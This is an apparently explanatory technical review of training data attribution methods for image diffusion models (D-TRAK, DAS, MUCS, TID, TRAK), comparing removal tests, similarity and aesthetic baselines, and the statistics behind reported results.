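D-TRAK did better than Journey-TRAK even at explaining individual generation steps, the task Journey-TRAK was designed for. Zheng and colleagues computed separate Journey-TRAK scores for steps 400 and 300, averaged over eight models, and used one D-TRAK ranking for both steps. On CIFAR-2, deleting D-TRAK's top 1,000 training images changed the generated images by a median distance of 7.4 for step 400 and 8.7 for step 300, compared with 6.6 and 7.0 for Journey-TRAK.

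None of these removal tests included a similarity score. The retraining test that Serrà and colleagues defend in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* does, and Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, used it again with newly trained models. In detail, it works like this:

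1. Train a model on the full dataset and generate 20 pictures.
2. For each picture, select the top 2% of a method's ranking. Delete all 20 selections from the training set together.
3. Retrain from scratch and generate the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise.
4. Compare each new picture with the old one using four measures: SSIM, which compares local structure in the pixels; SSCD, a network trained to detect copies; LPIPS; and CLIP similarity.
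5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random selections, and compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each measure. This is the probability that a picture changed more after the method's deletions than another picture did after random ones. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Both groups ran the procedure six times, which gives 120 pictures per dataset. They used CIFAR-10, the full ArtBench set and the 118,000 photographs of MS COCO, the last two at 64 by 64 pixels. Both groups also introduced new attribution methods.

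### Unlearning the query image

An unlearning method makes a copy of the trained model forget the query image by changing the copy until its denoising loss on that image rises. It then measures how much the loss has risen on every training image and ranks the images from largest rise to smallest. This reverses the procedure of deleting each training image in turn and checking the query image. Influence functions give a reason to expect this to work. If the output function is the denoising loss, the score $q^\top H^{-1}g_i$ doesn't change when $q$ and $g_i$ are swapped. For small changes, forgetting the query therefore raises the loss on a training image by as much as forgetting the training image raises the loss on the query.

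*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* introduced one such method, which raises the loss on the query image by gradient ascent and uses the Fisher information matrix to protect the parameters that matter most for other images. MUCS, by Serrà and colleagues, protects the rest of the model more directly by continuing ordinary training on the training set at the same time. It stops when the loss on the query image reaches 95% of the loss of an untrained network, so images that are harder to unlearn get more steps.

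MUCS also changes the scoring. Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of the original model on training image $i$ with noise draw $j$, and $L'_{ij}$ the loss after unlearning. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, the score is the average over 100 noise draws of

$$\frac{L'_{ij} - L_{ij}}{L'_{ij} + L_{ij}}$$

A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.09. Plain subtraction would give 0.1 for both. The method uses the same 100 noise draws for both models and all training images, and this choice mattered most. On MS COCO, the average AUC was 0.757 for the full method, 0.714 with plain subtraction and 0.614 with fresh noise for every measurement.

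### TID and TIDE

Liu and colleagues call their method TID, for Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy. Like DAS, it estimates how far the model's predictions on noisy versions of the query image would move after the deletion of a training image. Let $g_q$ and $g_i$ be the gradients of the sum of all predicted values for the query image and training image $i$, and let $C$ be the average of $gg^\top$ over the training set, in K-FAC form. The score is

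$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big(g_q^\top C^{-1} g_i\big)^2\Big]$$

TID uses the same noise for the query image and every training image. It also normalises the gradients layer by layer, so their length doesn't affect the score.

Liu and colleagues tested some of the open questions about D-TRAK and DAS by changing one part of the method at a time on CIFAR-10. The complete method had an average AUC of 0.835. The AUC was 0.814 with D-TRAK's gradient, which is the gradient of the squared size of the prediction, and 0.757 with the gradient of the denoising loss. D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK therefore also appears in a different kind of test and with a different curvature matrix. Adding the residual from the DAS formula gave no improvement, with an AUC of 0.832. This counts against the idea that the residual explains why DAS beats D-TRAK, although the residual might matter more when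 gradients are not normalised, or for the LDS.

Drawing fresh noise for each image lowered TID's AUC to 0.758, almost the same as DAS's 0.762. D-TRAK and DAS both draw noise separately for each image, so using the same noise for every image might improve them considerably.

TID has to go through the whole training set for every new query image. Its distilled version, TIDE, replaces the gradients with embeddings. A small network turns the generator's internal activations for a noisy image into an embedding of 768 numbers. Liu and colleagues computed TID scores for all pairs of images within each training batch, and trained the network so that cosine similarity between embeddings would reproduce TID's ranking, especially at the top. The network learned only from training images, but its rankings for generated query images still had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with TID's. Looking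 up a query with TIDE is an ordinary similarity search, but the embedding works only for the generator and dataset it was trained on.

### Where similarity draws level

The table gives the AUC averaged over the four measures. Where two figures appear, the first is from Serrà and colleagues and the second is from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.654 / 0.590 | 0.716 / 0.704 |
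| DINO similarity | 0.630 / 0.631 | 0.576 / 0.567 | 0.720 / 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 / 0.671 | 0.748 / 0.720 | 0.713 / 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.786 / 0.762 | 0.762 / 0.804 | 0.715 / 0.733 |
| Unlearning with the Fisher matrix | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 / 0.870 | 0.843 / 0.850 | 0.757 / 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The two papers share several authors and much of their code, so the second is only partly independent of the first. The same method's AUC differs between the papers by up to 0.064. This gives an idea of the noise, so smaller gaps between methods deserve little weight.

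On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench, MUCS, TID and TIDE do far better than similarity scores in the removal test. D-TRAK scored almost ten times as high as CLIP similarity in the LDS test on CIFAR-10, but in the removal test the difference is only 0.04 to 0.06. The removal test depends only on the top 2% of each ranking. The LDS adds up the scores of half the training set, including thousands of images that look nothing like the query, and similarity scores probably contain little information about those. CLIP similarity may therefore be reasonably good at finding the most important images but poor at ranking the rest.

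D-TRAK may also have performed worse because the model was different. Zheng and colleagues developed it for networks that predict noise, but the networks in the removal tests predict the clean image, so the squared size of the prediction is a different quantity.

On MS COCO, both kinds of similarity do about as well as D-TRAK and DAS, and MUCS and TID are still slightly ahead. Serrà and colleagues found a statistically significant lead for MUCS over the best older method on only one of the four measures. They also combined the rankings from CLIP, DINO and caption similarity, none of which requires the generator, and got an AUC of 0.755, about the same as MUCS. Adding MUCS to the three raised it to 0.801. On CIFAR-10, combining MUCS with similarity scores lowered the AUC from 0.897 to 0.713. They based the weights in these combinations loosely on how well each method had done in the same tests,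 so the gain on MS COCO may be somewhat overstated.

The result on MS COCO also depends on how change in the image is measured. When Liu and colleagues measured it with CLIP, DINO and CLIP similarity had AUCs of 0.811 and 0.799, ahead of TID at 0.788 and DAS at 0.739. With SSIM, TID (0.773) and DAS (0.718) scored higher than DINO (0.683) and CLIP similarity (0.648). Using CLIP both to choose the images and to judge the result is partly circular, but that objection doesn't apply to DINO. Similarity seems to find the images that determine what a picture shows, while the gradient methods seem better at finding those that determine its layout.

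It isn't clear why MS COCO is different, but it may be because it covers many more subjects. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, all the methods Liu and colleagues compared ranked skateboarding photographs highest. The top 2% of MS COCO is about 2,400 images, which may include much of what the model can learn about a subject like skateboarding. The top 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, and even if they all show cars, 4,000 other images of cars remain.

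The procedure puts similarity at a slight disadvantage because CLIP tends to select the same typical images for many queries, so combining the 20 selections removes fewer images in total. Liu and colleagues report that CLIP's selections removed 21% of ArtBench and 26% of CIFAR-10, compared with 28% and 31% for TID and 33% for random selection. Removing fewer images probably explains some of the gap on ArtBench. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap on CIFAR-10, because TIDE still had an AUC of 0.784 there when it selected only 1% of the training set per query, which removes at most 20% in total.

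The near-random results for unlearning with the Fisher matrix may well come from the implementation or its settings rather than the method itself. In the deletion experiment by Wang and colleagues, unlearning clearly beat random selection. Serrà and colleagues used their own implementation and tuned it only on CIFAR-10. Its selections for different pictures overlapped by 26% to 40%, compared with 3% to 4% for MUCS and 2% for random selection, so it returned many of the same images regardless of the query.

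### A test with known exemplars

In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained text-to-image model on known exemplar images, for example of one object or in one artist's style, and generated new pictures with it. They then mixed the exemplars into a large collection of other images and checked whether an attribution method retrieved them. The exemplars serve as ground truth because fine-tuning on them guarantees that they influenced the new pictures, so nobody has to retrain the model without them.

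This test favours embedding similarity because a model is customised to make pictures that look like the exemplars, so the images that influence its output also resemble it. The test counts an image from the original training set as a wrong answer even if it helped the model draw the background and deleting it would have changed the picture. The test also contains few cases like the lighthouse photographs, in which many near-duplicates share the influence.

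The test also didn't compare embeddings with gradient methods. According to Zheng and colleagues, Wang, Efros and colleagues considered it intractable at the time to estimate influence in an already trained model. They instead used the customised models to train better embeddings. The benchmark matches one real situation well, where someone fine-tunes a generator on a living artist's work and the artist wants to find out which paintings were used. It is much less informative about a generator trained on millions of images at once.

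### What a ranking costs

Serrà and colleagues measured the time per query image on one H100 GPU. The table gives it in minutes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D-TRAK | 57 | 36 | 101 |
| DAS | 67 | 41 | 114 |
| MUCS | 23 | 24 | 57 |

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, place DAS among the methods that take at most a fraction of a second per query. They assume that the projected gradients of the training images are already stored, while the times in the table appear to include computing them. DAS is therefore slow for one disputed picture, but a service that traces thousands can spread the time spent computing the gradients over all of them. MUCS and TID gain little from such preparation, because both have to go through the whole training set again for every query. TIDE takes only milliseconds per query, less time than generating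 the picture, but it has to be trained first.

On CIFAR-10 and the paintings, MUCS and TID are worth the extra computation, since their AUC is 0.19 to 0.30 higher than that of the better similarity score. On MS COCO, their AUC is only 0.01 to 0.05 higher, and DINO similarity does as well as D-TRAK and DAS in a few seconds. Of the three datasets, MS COCO most resembles the varied, captioned images that commercial generators are trained on, but it is thousands of times smaller, and no experiment has yet established whether similarity still performs about as well at that scale.

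## When similarity and aesthetic scores beat gradient methods

Gradient methods predict training data's effect on a single generated image better than similarity scores do, but they lose most of that advantage when the target is a property of the whole model. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tried to credit labellers, celebrities and artists for three such properties. For celebrities and artists, pixel similarity predicted the properties of retrained models better than TRAK or D-TRAK did, and for artists, an aesthetic rating of their paintings did better still. In 2026, Lu and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Lin's, repeated most of the comparison on partly different models, and several rankings changed.

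### What the three properties measure

The labellers' experiment uses CIFAR-20, a set of 10,000 small photographs in 20 classes of flowers, vehicles, large carnivores and household devices. Each class had one labeller, whose job was to weed out wrongly labelled pictures. Lin and colleagues reason that careful labelling should lead to generated images that fall clearly into classes. They measure this with the Inception Score:

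$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p(y|x)$ is the list of class probabilities that a standard image classifier gives to image $x$, $p(y)$ is the average of these lists over all generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. Suppose the classifier has only two classes, and it gives half the images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each class, the divergence is 0.368 for every image, and the score is 1.44. The score would be 2 if the classifier were fully confident, and 1 if all the images were of one class.

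The experiment doesn't vary the quality of the labelling, though. Removing a labeller means removing all 500 images of one class, so the score probably depends more on how easy the class is to recognise than on how carefully the labeller worked.

The celebrities' experiment uses 895 photographs of 50 people from CelebA-HQ, and its property is the diversity of the generated faces. Lin and colleagues generate 1,024 faces with the model trained on everybody, embed them with BLIP (a network trained on images and text), and sort the embeddings into 20 clusters. For each retrained model, they generate another 1,024 faces, assign each one to a cluster, and compute the entropy of the shares $p_k$:

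$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if all faces land in one cluster and 3.00 if they spread evenly over all 20. Lin and colleagues treat the clusters as demographic groups, but an algorithm formed them by grouping similar embeddings, so they may also reflect pose, lighting or background.

The artists' experiment uses Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists. An aesthetic predictor, a linear model on CLIP embeddings, rates 50 generated paintings, and the property measured is the 90th percentile of the ratings. This percentile suits someone who generates many pictures and keeps only the best, but it is noisy because with 50 pictures it depends almost entirely on the fifth and sixth best.

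### From images to contributors

A similarity or gradient method gives a score $\tau_i(x_j)$ to training image $i$ for generated image $x_j$, but the experiments need one score per contributor for the whole model. To get one, the researchers first average over the $J$ generated images:

$$\bar\tau_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tau_i(x_j)$$

Then they combine the $\bar\tau_i$ across each contributor's images, summing them for TRAK and influence functions and taking either the average or the maximum for similarity scores.

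The method of combining each artist's scores can reverse a ranking. For example, one artist might have two paintings with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another might have 20 paintings with scores of 0.3 each. The sums are then 1 and 6, the averages 0.5 and 0.3, and the maxima 0.9 and 0.3, so only the sum puts the second artist ahead.

On CIFAR-20, every class has the same number of images, so summing and averaging image scores rank the classes in the same order. The choice should also matter little for the celebrities, who have an average of 18 photographs each and at least 15. It could matter a lot for the artists, and neither team reports TRAK scores averaged over an artist's paintings. So on the paintings, TRAK and similarity differ in how they combine image scores as well as in how they score each image.

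Lin and colleagues also use two scores that are not calculated separately for each generated picture. For the artists, they run the aesthetic predictor on the training paintings and take each artist's average or maximum rating. For the celebrities, they measure the distance from each photograph's embedding to the centres of the face clusters.

### Results with half the contributors

The table gives the LDS, in percent, for predicting models retrained on random halves of the contributors.

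| Method | CIFAR-20, Inception Score | Faces, diversity | Paintings, aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity, average | −11.81 | −8.91 | 11.24 |
| Pixel similarity, maximum | −31.80 | 21.70 | 14.61 |
| CLIP similarity, average | −21.27 | −32.23 | −6.96 |
| CLIP similarity, maximum | 11.31 | −0.93 | −1.75 |
| Gradient similarity, average | 5.79 | −18.32 | 0.25 |
| Gradient similarity, maximum | −0.89 | −12.90 | 10.48 |
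| Embedding distance, average | – | 13.83 | – |
| Aesthetic score, average | – | – | 24.85 |
| Aesthetic score, maximum | – | – | 21.36 |
| Relative influence | 5.23 | −1.07 | −5.02 |
| Renormalised influence | 11.39 | 10.17 | −11.41 |
| TRAK | 7.94 | 3.22 | −8.18 |
| Journey-TRAK | −42.92 | −2.88 | −11.41 |
| D-TRAK | 10.90 | −27.23 | 11.30 |

The average CLIP similarity figure for CIFAR-20 comes from the paper's appendix. The main table gives 5.79, the same value as in the gradient similarity row, which is almost certainly a copying error.

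On the paintings, the average aesthetic score beats TRAK by 33 points and D-TRAK by 14. On the faces, maximum pixel similarity beats TRAK by 18 points and D-TRAK, whose ranking is backwards, by 49. On CIFAR-20, renormalised influence, maximum CLIP similarity and D-TRAK are all around 11%, so similarity has no lead.

The success of pixel similarity doesn't extend to CLIP similarity. Neither version has a clearly positive LDS on the faces or the paintings, although CLIP is the more sophisticated measure of resemblance and probably the one most people would try first.

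### How much of this could be chance

Lin and colleagues report 95% intervals of between 0.4 and 7 points for these figures. The intervals come from three runs with different random seeds and appear to leave out the random variation from drawing the subsets, so they may make most of the gaps look more secure than they are. With 100 subsets, the number used for the paintings, the LDS of an uninformative ranking varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each run had drawn its own subsets, the three results would scatter by at least that much, and the intervals would be about 11 points either way. Many are far narrower, so the runs must have shared their subsets.

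The difference between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 14 points. On the paintings, the aesthetic score leads TRAK by 2.3 standard deviations and D-TRAK by only one. On the faces, maximum pixel similarity leads TRAK by 1.3 standard deviations and D-TRAK by 3.5, assuming there were 100 subsets for the faces as well.

Noticing only the best similarity score on each dataset also creates a selection effect, because pixel and CLIP similarity each come in two versions and so have four chances to do well. The best of four uninformative rankings would have an LDS of about 10% on average, so the 14.61% for maximum pixel similarity on the paintings is weak evidence that the method works.

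Repeating the test with other subset sizes helps because it requires new subsets. Lin and colleagues did this with $\alpha$, the share of contributors kept, set to 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the LDS for the paintings, with the reported intervals.

| Method | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, average | 24.8 ± 3.0 | 24.9 ± 2.3 | 13.2 ± 7.8 |
| Aesthetic score, maximum | 31.7 ± 3.0 | 21.4 ± 3.7 | 7.5 ± 11.7 |
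| Pixel similarity, maximum | 16.6 ± 3.0 | 14.6 ± 2.7 | 3.4 ± 10.6 |
| Gradient similarity, maximum | 22.1 ± 9.0 | 10.5 ± 3.1 | 1.3 ± 4.2 |
| D-TRAK | 19.4 ± 3.3 | 11.3 ± 3.5 | 17.7 ± 6.9 |
| TRAK | −0.9 ± 4.7 | −8.2 ± 1.3 | −6.8 ± 13.4 |

With three quarters of the artists kept, D-TRAK has a higher LDS than the average aesthetic score, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. Averaged over the three subset sizes, the LDS is 21% for the aesthetic score, 16% for D-TRAK, 12% for maximum pixel similarity and −5% for TRAK. Each of these averages would vary by about 6 points by chance, so the aesthetic score appears to beat TRAK but may not beat D-TRAK.

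On the faces, maximum pixel similarity beats D-TRAK at all three subset sizes, with an LDS of 9.5%, 21.7% and 24.8% against −30.8%, −27.2% and −23.7%. On CIFAR-20, D-TRAK reaches 21.0% and 21.9% at the two sizes missing from the main table, higher than any similarity score there. So on two of the three datasets, D-TRAK scores lowest with the half-sized subsets, which are the results most readers will look at.

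The results also depend on the implementation. An earlier version of the paper reports an LDS of 25.9% on the faces for average gradient similarity, the best of all the baselines, and 12.7% for relative influence. The final appendix reports −18.3% and −1.1% for the same two methods, while the pixel and CLIP results are unchanged.

### Removing the top-ranked contributors

In the removal test by Lin and colleagues, the top 40% of contributors are eight classes, 20 celebrities or 103 artists. The test has no random deletions for comparison.

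On CIFAR-20, the paper's versions give conflicting results for which baseline did better. In the text of the earlier version, Lin and colleagues report that the Inception Score fell by 15.1% without the classes that CLIP similarity ranked highest, and by 8.6% without those that D-TRAK ranked highest. In the final version's appendix, however, the sample images have Inception Scores of 6.37 for CLIP similarity and 5.87 for D-TRAK. The figures for Lin and colleagues' own method imply that the full model scored about 6.99, so the drops would be 9% for CLIP similarity and 16% for D-TRAK, close to the earlier percentages with the two names swapped. A mix-up seems likely, and if the appendix is right, D-TRAK, the gradient method, did better on this test.

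For the faces, the earlier version reports that diversity fell by 7.3% without the celebrities that gradient similarity ranked highest, but rose by 2.6% without those chosen by relative influence. The 7.3% drop agrees with the earlier LDS for gradient similarity and contradicts the final LDS.

The evidence for the aesthetic score is better. Lin and colleagues show two sets of generated paintings, with ratings for pictures on either side of the 90th percentile, so we can estimate roughly where it lies. After they removed the artists with the highest average aesthetic score, the percentile was between 7.22 and 7.26 in one set and between 7.18 and 7.26 in the other. The ranges were 7.44 to 7.49 and 7.35 to 7.46 after removing the artists chosen by D-TRAK, and 7.48 to 7.50 and 7.26 to 7.31 after removing those chosen by maximum pixel similarity. Removing the artists chosen by aesthetic score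 lowered the percentile most in both sets, although the methods may have removed different numbers of paintings.

### The same baselines a year later

Lu and colleagues used the same CIFAR-20 classes and the same 258 artists in 2026, but changed several other things.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model for CIFAR-20 | 35.7 million parameters, not told the class | 10.4 million parameters, told the class |
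| Prompt for the paintings | "a Post-Impressionist painting" | the same, followed by the artist's name |
| Property for the paintings | 90th percentile of 50 ratings | average of 150 ratings |
| Random seeds | 3 | 5 |

The base model for the paintings may also have changed. The main text names Stable Diffusion v1.5, but the appendix links to miniSD, the smaller-image version used in the 2025 experiments.

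With half the artists kept, the LDS of the average aesthetic score fell from 24.9% to 10.7%, and TRAK's was −3.5%. In another version of the 2026 paper, the figures are 6.9% for the aesthetic score and −5.3% for TRAK. The aesthetic score still beats TRAK in both versions, but only by about one standard deviation. Average pixel similarity did about as well as the aesthetic score, at 10.5%.

On CIFAR-20, the Inception Score results favour TRAK more than they did in 2025. TRAK had an LDS of 24.1%, compared with 20.4% for maximum CLIP similarity, but GMValuator, which also relies purely on similarity, scored higher than both at 27.9%. Relative influence, renormalised influence and DAS all came within 1.4 points of TRAK, but the four methods share most of their calculation, so their results aren't independent confirmations. DAS stays within 0.8 points of TRAK for all five properties in the 2026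 paper, which is surprising for a method that squares its scores and suggests that this implementation computes nearly the same thing as TRAK.

The next table compares the two years by average LDS over the three subset sizes. An uninformative score would vary by about 6 points around zero.

| Method | Inception Score, 2025 | Inception Score, 2026 | Paintings, 2025 | Paintings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
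| Pixel similarity, maximum | −24 | −19 | 12 | 9 |
| CLIP similarity, maximum | 9 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| GMValuator | – | 17 | – | 5 |
| Gradient similarity, average | 1 | 20 | −1 | 4 |
| Aesthetic score, average | – | – | 21 | 10 |
| TRAK | 6 | 16 | −5 | 3 |
| Journey-TRAK | −38 | 6 | −11 | −12 |
| D-TRAK | 18 | 8 | 16 | −21 |

After the prompt and summary statistic were changed, the results for pixel and CLIP similarity moved by 5 points or less, while D-TRAK's result on the paintings fell from 16% to −21%. One of the figures behind the −21% may be a copying error, because the paper prints the same value and interval for two subset sizes, but the result at the remaining size is just as negative. Using D-TRAK to divide money among these artists would have favoured roughly the right people in the first set-up and the wrong ones in the second.

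Journey-TRAK's results show that reversing a negatively correlated ranking may not fix it. Its LDS of −38% on CIFAR-20 was the largest in magnitude of any baseline in 2025, but the same reversal would have given an LDS of about −6% on the 2026 model.

The similarity scores are stable partly because they ignore the generator's parameters and because the two experiments share their training images. A stable score can also be consistently wrong, as maximum pixel similarity is for the Inception Score.

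For CIFAR-20, Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. With half the classes kept, maximum CLIP similarity had an LDS of −17.8% for FID, and TRAK had 12.8%. Both had positive LDSs for the Inception Score, where higher is better. Whether or not Lu and colleagues flipped the sign of the FID, one method's predictions must therefore correlate positively with quality on one measure and negatively on the other. Credit based on "image quality" can thus depend on which of these two standard measures is used.

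On a third dataset, of 4,468 product photographs from 100 fashion brands, neither gradient methods nor image-similarity scores had a convincing lead. The generator was FLUX.1, a much larger model, fine-tuned with LoRA. For the diversity of the generated products, average gradient similarity (19.4%), D-TRAK (17.6%) and average CLIP similarity (14.8%) were close. For perceptual distance from the training photographs, maximum pixel similarity (22.3%) was ahead of renormalised influence (16.0%), but its interval was 14 points either way.

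### Removing the bottom as well as the top

Lu and colleagues also retrained after removing the lowest-ranked artists, which serves as a rough control for the removal test. If a ranking is informative, removing the top artists should lower the average aesthetic rating more than removing the bottom ones. The table gives the percentage change in that rating.

| Artists removed | Aesthetic score: top | Aesthetic score: bottom | Pixel similarity: top | Pixel similarity: bottom | Relative influence: top | Relative influence: bottom |
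|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.3 | −2.6 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| 10% | −5.0 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −4.1 | −1.3 |
| 15% | −3.7 | −2.2 | −4.0 | −0.8 | −3.5 | +1.1 |
| 20% | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| 30% | −2.4 | +3.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −0.1 |

The aesthetic score looks best of the three in the top columns when few artists are removed, but removing the 20% of artists with the lowest aesthetic scores did exactly as much damage as removing the 20% with the highest. Averaged over the five rows, the difference between top and bottom is 2.5 points for the aesthetic score, 1.9 for relative influence and 0.7 for pixel similarity. Many individual entries have standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, so the aesthetic score and relative influence are indistinguishable. Relative influence had a slightly negative LDS on the same property. That may be noise, or relative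 influence may be somewhat better at picking out the extremes than at ranking everyone else.

The control matters even more on CIFAR-20. Removing the single class that GMValuator ranked highest lowered the Inception Score by 20.2%, and removing the one it ranked lowest lowered it by 20.6%. Any one class in 20 is unlikely to matter that much, so the retrained models probably differ from the original in some other way that lowers the score. If so, only the difference between removing top-ranked and bottom-ranked classes is informative. That difference grows to 14 percentage points when eight classes are removed.

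### The loss is not the property

The best explanation for the weakness of TRAK and its relatives is that they estimate the wrong quantity. For the average aesthetic rating, the output function is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} a\big(G_\theta(z_j)\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the starting noise, $G_\theta$ the whole generation process and $a$ the aesthetic predictor. An influence function for this property would need the gradient of $F$, which means differentiating through the predictor and then through 100 denoising steps. The baselines use the average gradient of the denoising loss on the generated images instead:

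$$\bar q = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\nabla_\theta L(x_j;\theta)$$

Because TRAK's score is linear in the query gradient, averaging the scores over the generated images is the same as computing one score with the average query gradient $\bar q$. This score estimates how much a contributor helps the model denoise its typical output. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor and negative correlations to the lack of a direct link between the loss gradient and the property.

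Training images that help the model denoise its output don't necessarily contribute to the property being measured, and for diversity the two should often conflict. A typical face helps with denoising but, as with CLIP similarity, counts against diversity. D-TRAK's negative results on the faces are consistent with this, as is the finding that the top contributors identified by Lin and colleagues' own method come mostly from outside the majority clusters.

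Cancellation among gradients may be a further problem, though neither paper discusses it. At the end of training, the gradients of the denoising loss over the training set average out to roughly zero. If the generated images are distributed like the training images, their gradients should nearly cancel too, so $\bar q$ contains little besides noise and whatever distinguishes the generated images from the real ones. Averaging over more images removes more of the signal. D-TRAK avoids the cancellation because training doesn't drive the gradient of the squared prediction to zero. This would explain why D-TRAK had larger correlations than TRAK, some positive and some negative, on all three properties in 2025. But TRAK had the larger correlation for CIFAR-20 in the 2026 results, so cancellation explains at most part of the difference between the methods.

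One could test the explanation by putting the gradient of $F$ into TRAK's formula. The aesthetic predictor and the Inception Score are both differentiable, so for these two the main obstacle is the memory and time needed to differentiate through the generation process. The other properties are harder. Each face is assigned entirely to one cluster, so the gradient of the entropy is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient of a 90th percentile comes from only one or two of the 50 pictures.

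### Why an aesthetic score might work

The aesthetic score avoids this mismatch because the same predictor rates both the training paintings and the generated ones. If a model's output resembles its training data, training on higher-rated paintings should lead to higher-rated output. The score requires only one CLIP embedding per painting and no gradients.

The explanation is plausible for the 2025 result but fits the 2026 one less well. Naming the artists in the prompts should tie each generated picture more closely to one artist's paintings. Averaging 150 ratings should also reduce noise. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, the average of 150 has about a third of the sampling error of the 90th percentile of 50. Both changes should have helped the aesthetic score, yet its LDS fell by more than half. Perhaps the base model had already learned many of the artists by name,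 so its pictures depended less on the paintings used for fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this.

The score may also be less accurate because an artist's average ignores how many paintings the artist supplied. Suppose one artist has two paintings rated 7 and another has 100 rated 5. The average over all the paintings is 5.04, but the LDS test adds the two artists' averages, 7 and 5, with equal weight. A natural alternative, which neither team tried, would be to subtract the overall average from each painting's rating and sum the differences for each artist.

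The approach doesn't carry over easily to other properties. Diversity, unlike aesthetic quality, is a property of a collection, so a single face can't be rated for it. The nearest equivalent that Lin and colleagues tried, the distance from the cluster centres, had an LDS of 13.8% on average and 7.3% at the maximum, below maximum pixel similarity. The aesthetic score and the property also share a predictor, so any quirk of the predictor improves the score's results. If the predictor overrates sunsets, artists who paint them will get credit for raising the rating, whether or not people prefer the pictures. Paying artists by such a score would also reward them for submitting whatever the predictor rates highly.

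The success of maximum pixel similarity on the faces has no comparable explanation. The method might pick out people whose photographs have unusual backgrounds or lighting, which would spread the generated faces over more clusters if the clusters partly reflect those features. This is speculation, and relying on the result would be unwise because there is no second experiment on the same faces.

### Could better settings rescue the gradient methods?

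Lin and colleagues ran TRAK and its variants on a single finished model, with one noise draw at each of 100 noise levels, instead of averaging over several models. This probably made the scores less accurate, but it can't explain the results, because TRAK beat similarity with just one model in the LDS tests on single images. Using more models would make the scores less noisy without changing what they estimate.

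The damping could matter more. Lin and colleagues used Zheng and colleagues' damping value for D-TRAK instead of tuning it for their own models, and D-TRAK's scores for single images are very sensitive to this value. Poor damping would more likely produce an LDS near zero than the strongly negative values on the faces, but it might explain some of the differences between the 2025 and 2026 results.

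Lin and colleagues' own method estimates each artist's effect from models trained on many different groups of artists. On the same retrained models, it had an LDS of 61% for the paintings, so noise in those models isn't the main obstacle there either. For the faces, its LDS was only 26%, not much higher than that of maximum pixel similarity.

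## Why summed per-image scores can misstate a group's effect

In the experiments on celebrities and artists, Lin and colleagues scored each contributor by summing the TRAK scores of that contributor's images. Even if every score had been right for its own image, the sum could still have been wrong for the contributor, because the effects of removing single images may not add up to the effect of removing them together. An estimate that works for a tiny change in the training data may also fail for a large one.

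### When the true effects do not add

Suppose a training set contains two copies of the only painting in some style, and the generator can produce the style if it is trained on at least one copy. Let the output function be 1 if the generator can produce the style and 0 if it can't. Deleting one copy leaves the output at 1, so each leave-one-out effect is 0, and so is their sum. Deleting both copies takes the output from 1 to 0, so the joint effect is 1. The per-image scores in this example are exact, so more accurate scores would not remove the mismatch.

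The error can also go the other way. If the generator needed both of two different paintings to learn the style, deleting either would lose it. Each leave-one-out effect would be 1, and the sum of 2 would be twice the joint effect. So redundant images make the sum too small, and images that complement each other make it too large. (The Shapley value would give each painting half the credit in both cases.)

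### When the estimate reaches too far

Now take a model that consists of a single number, the average $\mu$ of $n$ training values. The influence function estimates that deleting the value $x_i$ shifts the model by $(\mu - x_i)/n$. To find the true effect of deleting a group $S$ of $m$ values, note that all the values add up to $n\mu$, so the remaining ones add up to $n\mu - \sum_{i\in S} x_i$. Dividing this by $n-m$ gives the new average, and subtracting $\mu$ gives the shift:

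$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}(\mu - x_i)}{n-m} = \frac{n}{n-m}\cdot\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\mu - x_i}{n}$$

The true shift is $n/(n-m)$ times the summed influence. With $n = 100$, this can reverse the order of two groups:

| Group size | Summed influence | Factor | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If the groups had the same size, the factor would be the same for both and the order could not change.

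The two faults overlap. The exact leave-one-out effect of a value is $(\mu - x_i)/(n-1)$, so summing exact effects for the larger group would give 0.253, hardly better than 0.25. But here the error depends only on the group's size, so one can correct it without retraining, unlike the error for the two copies of the painting.

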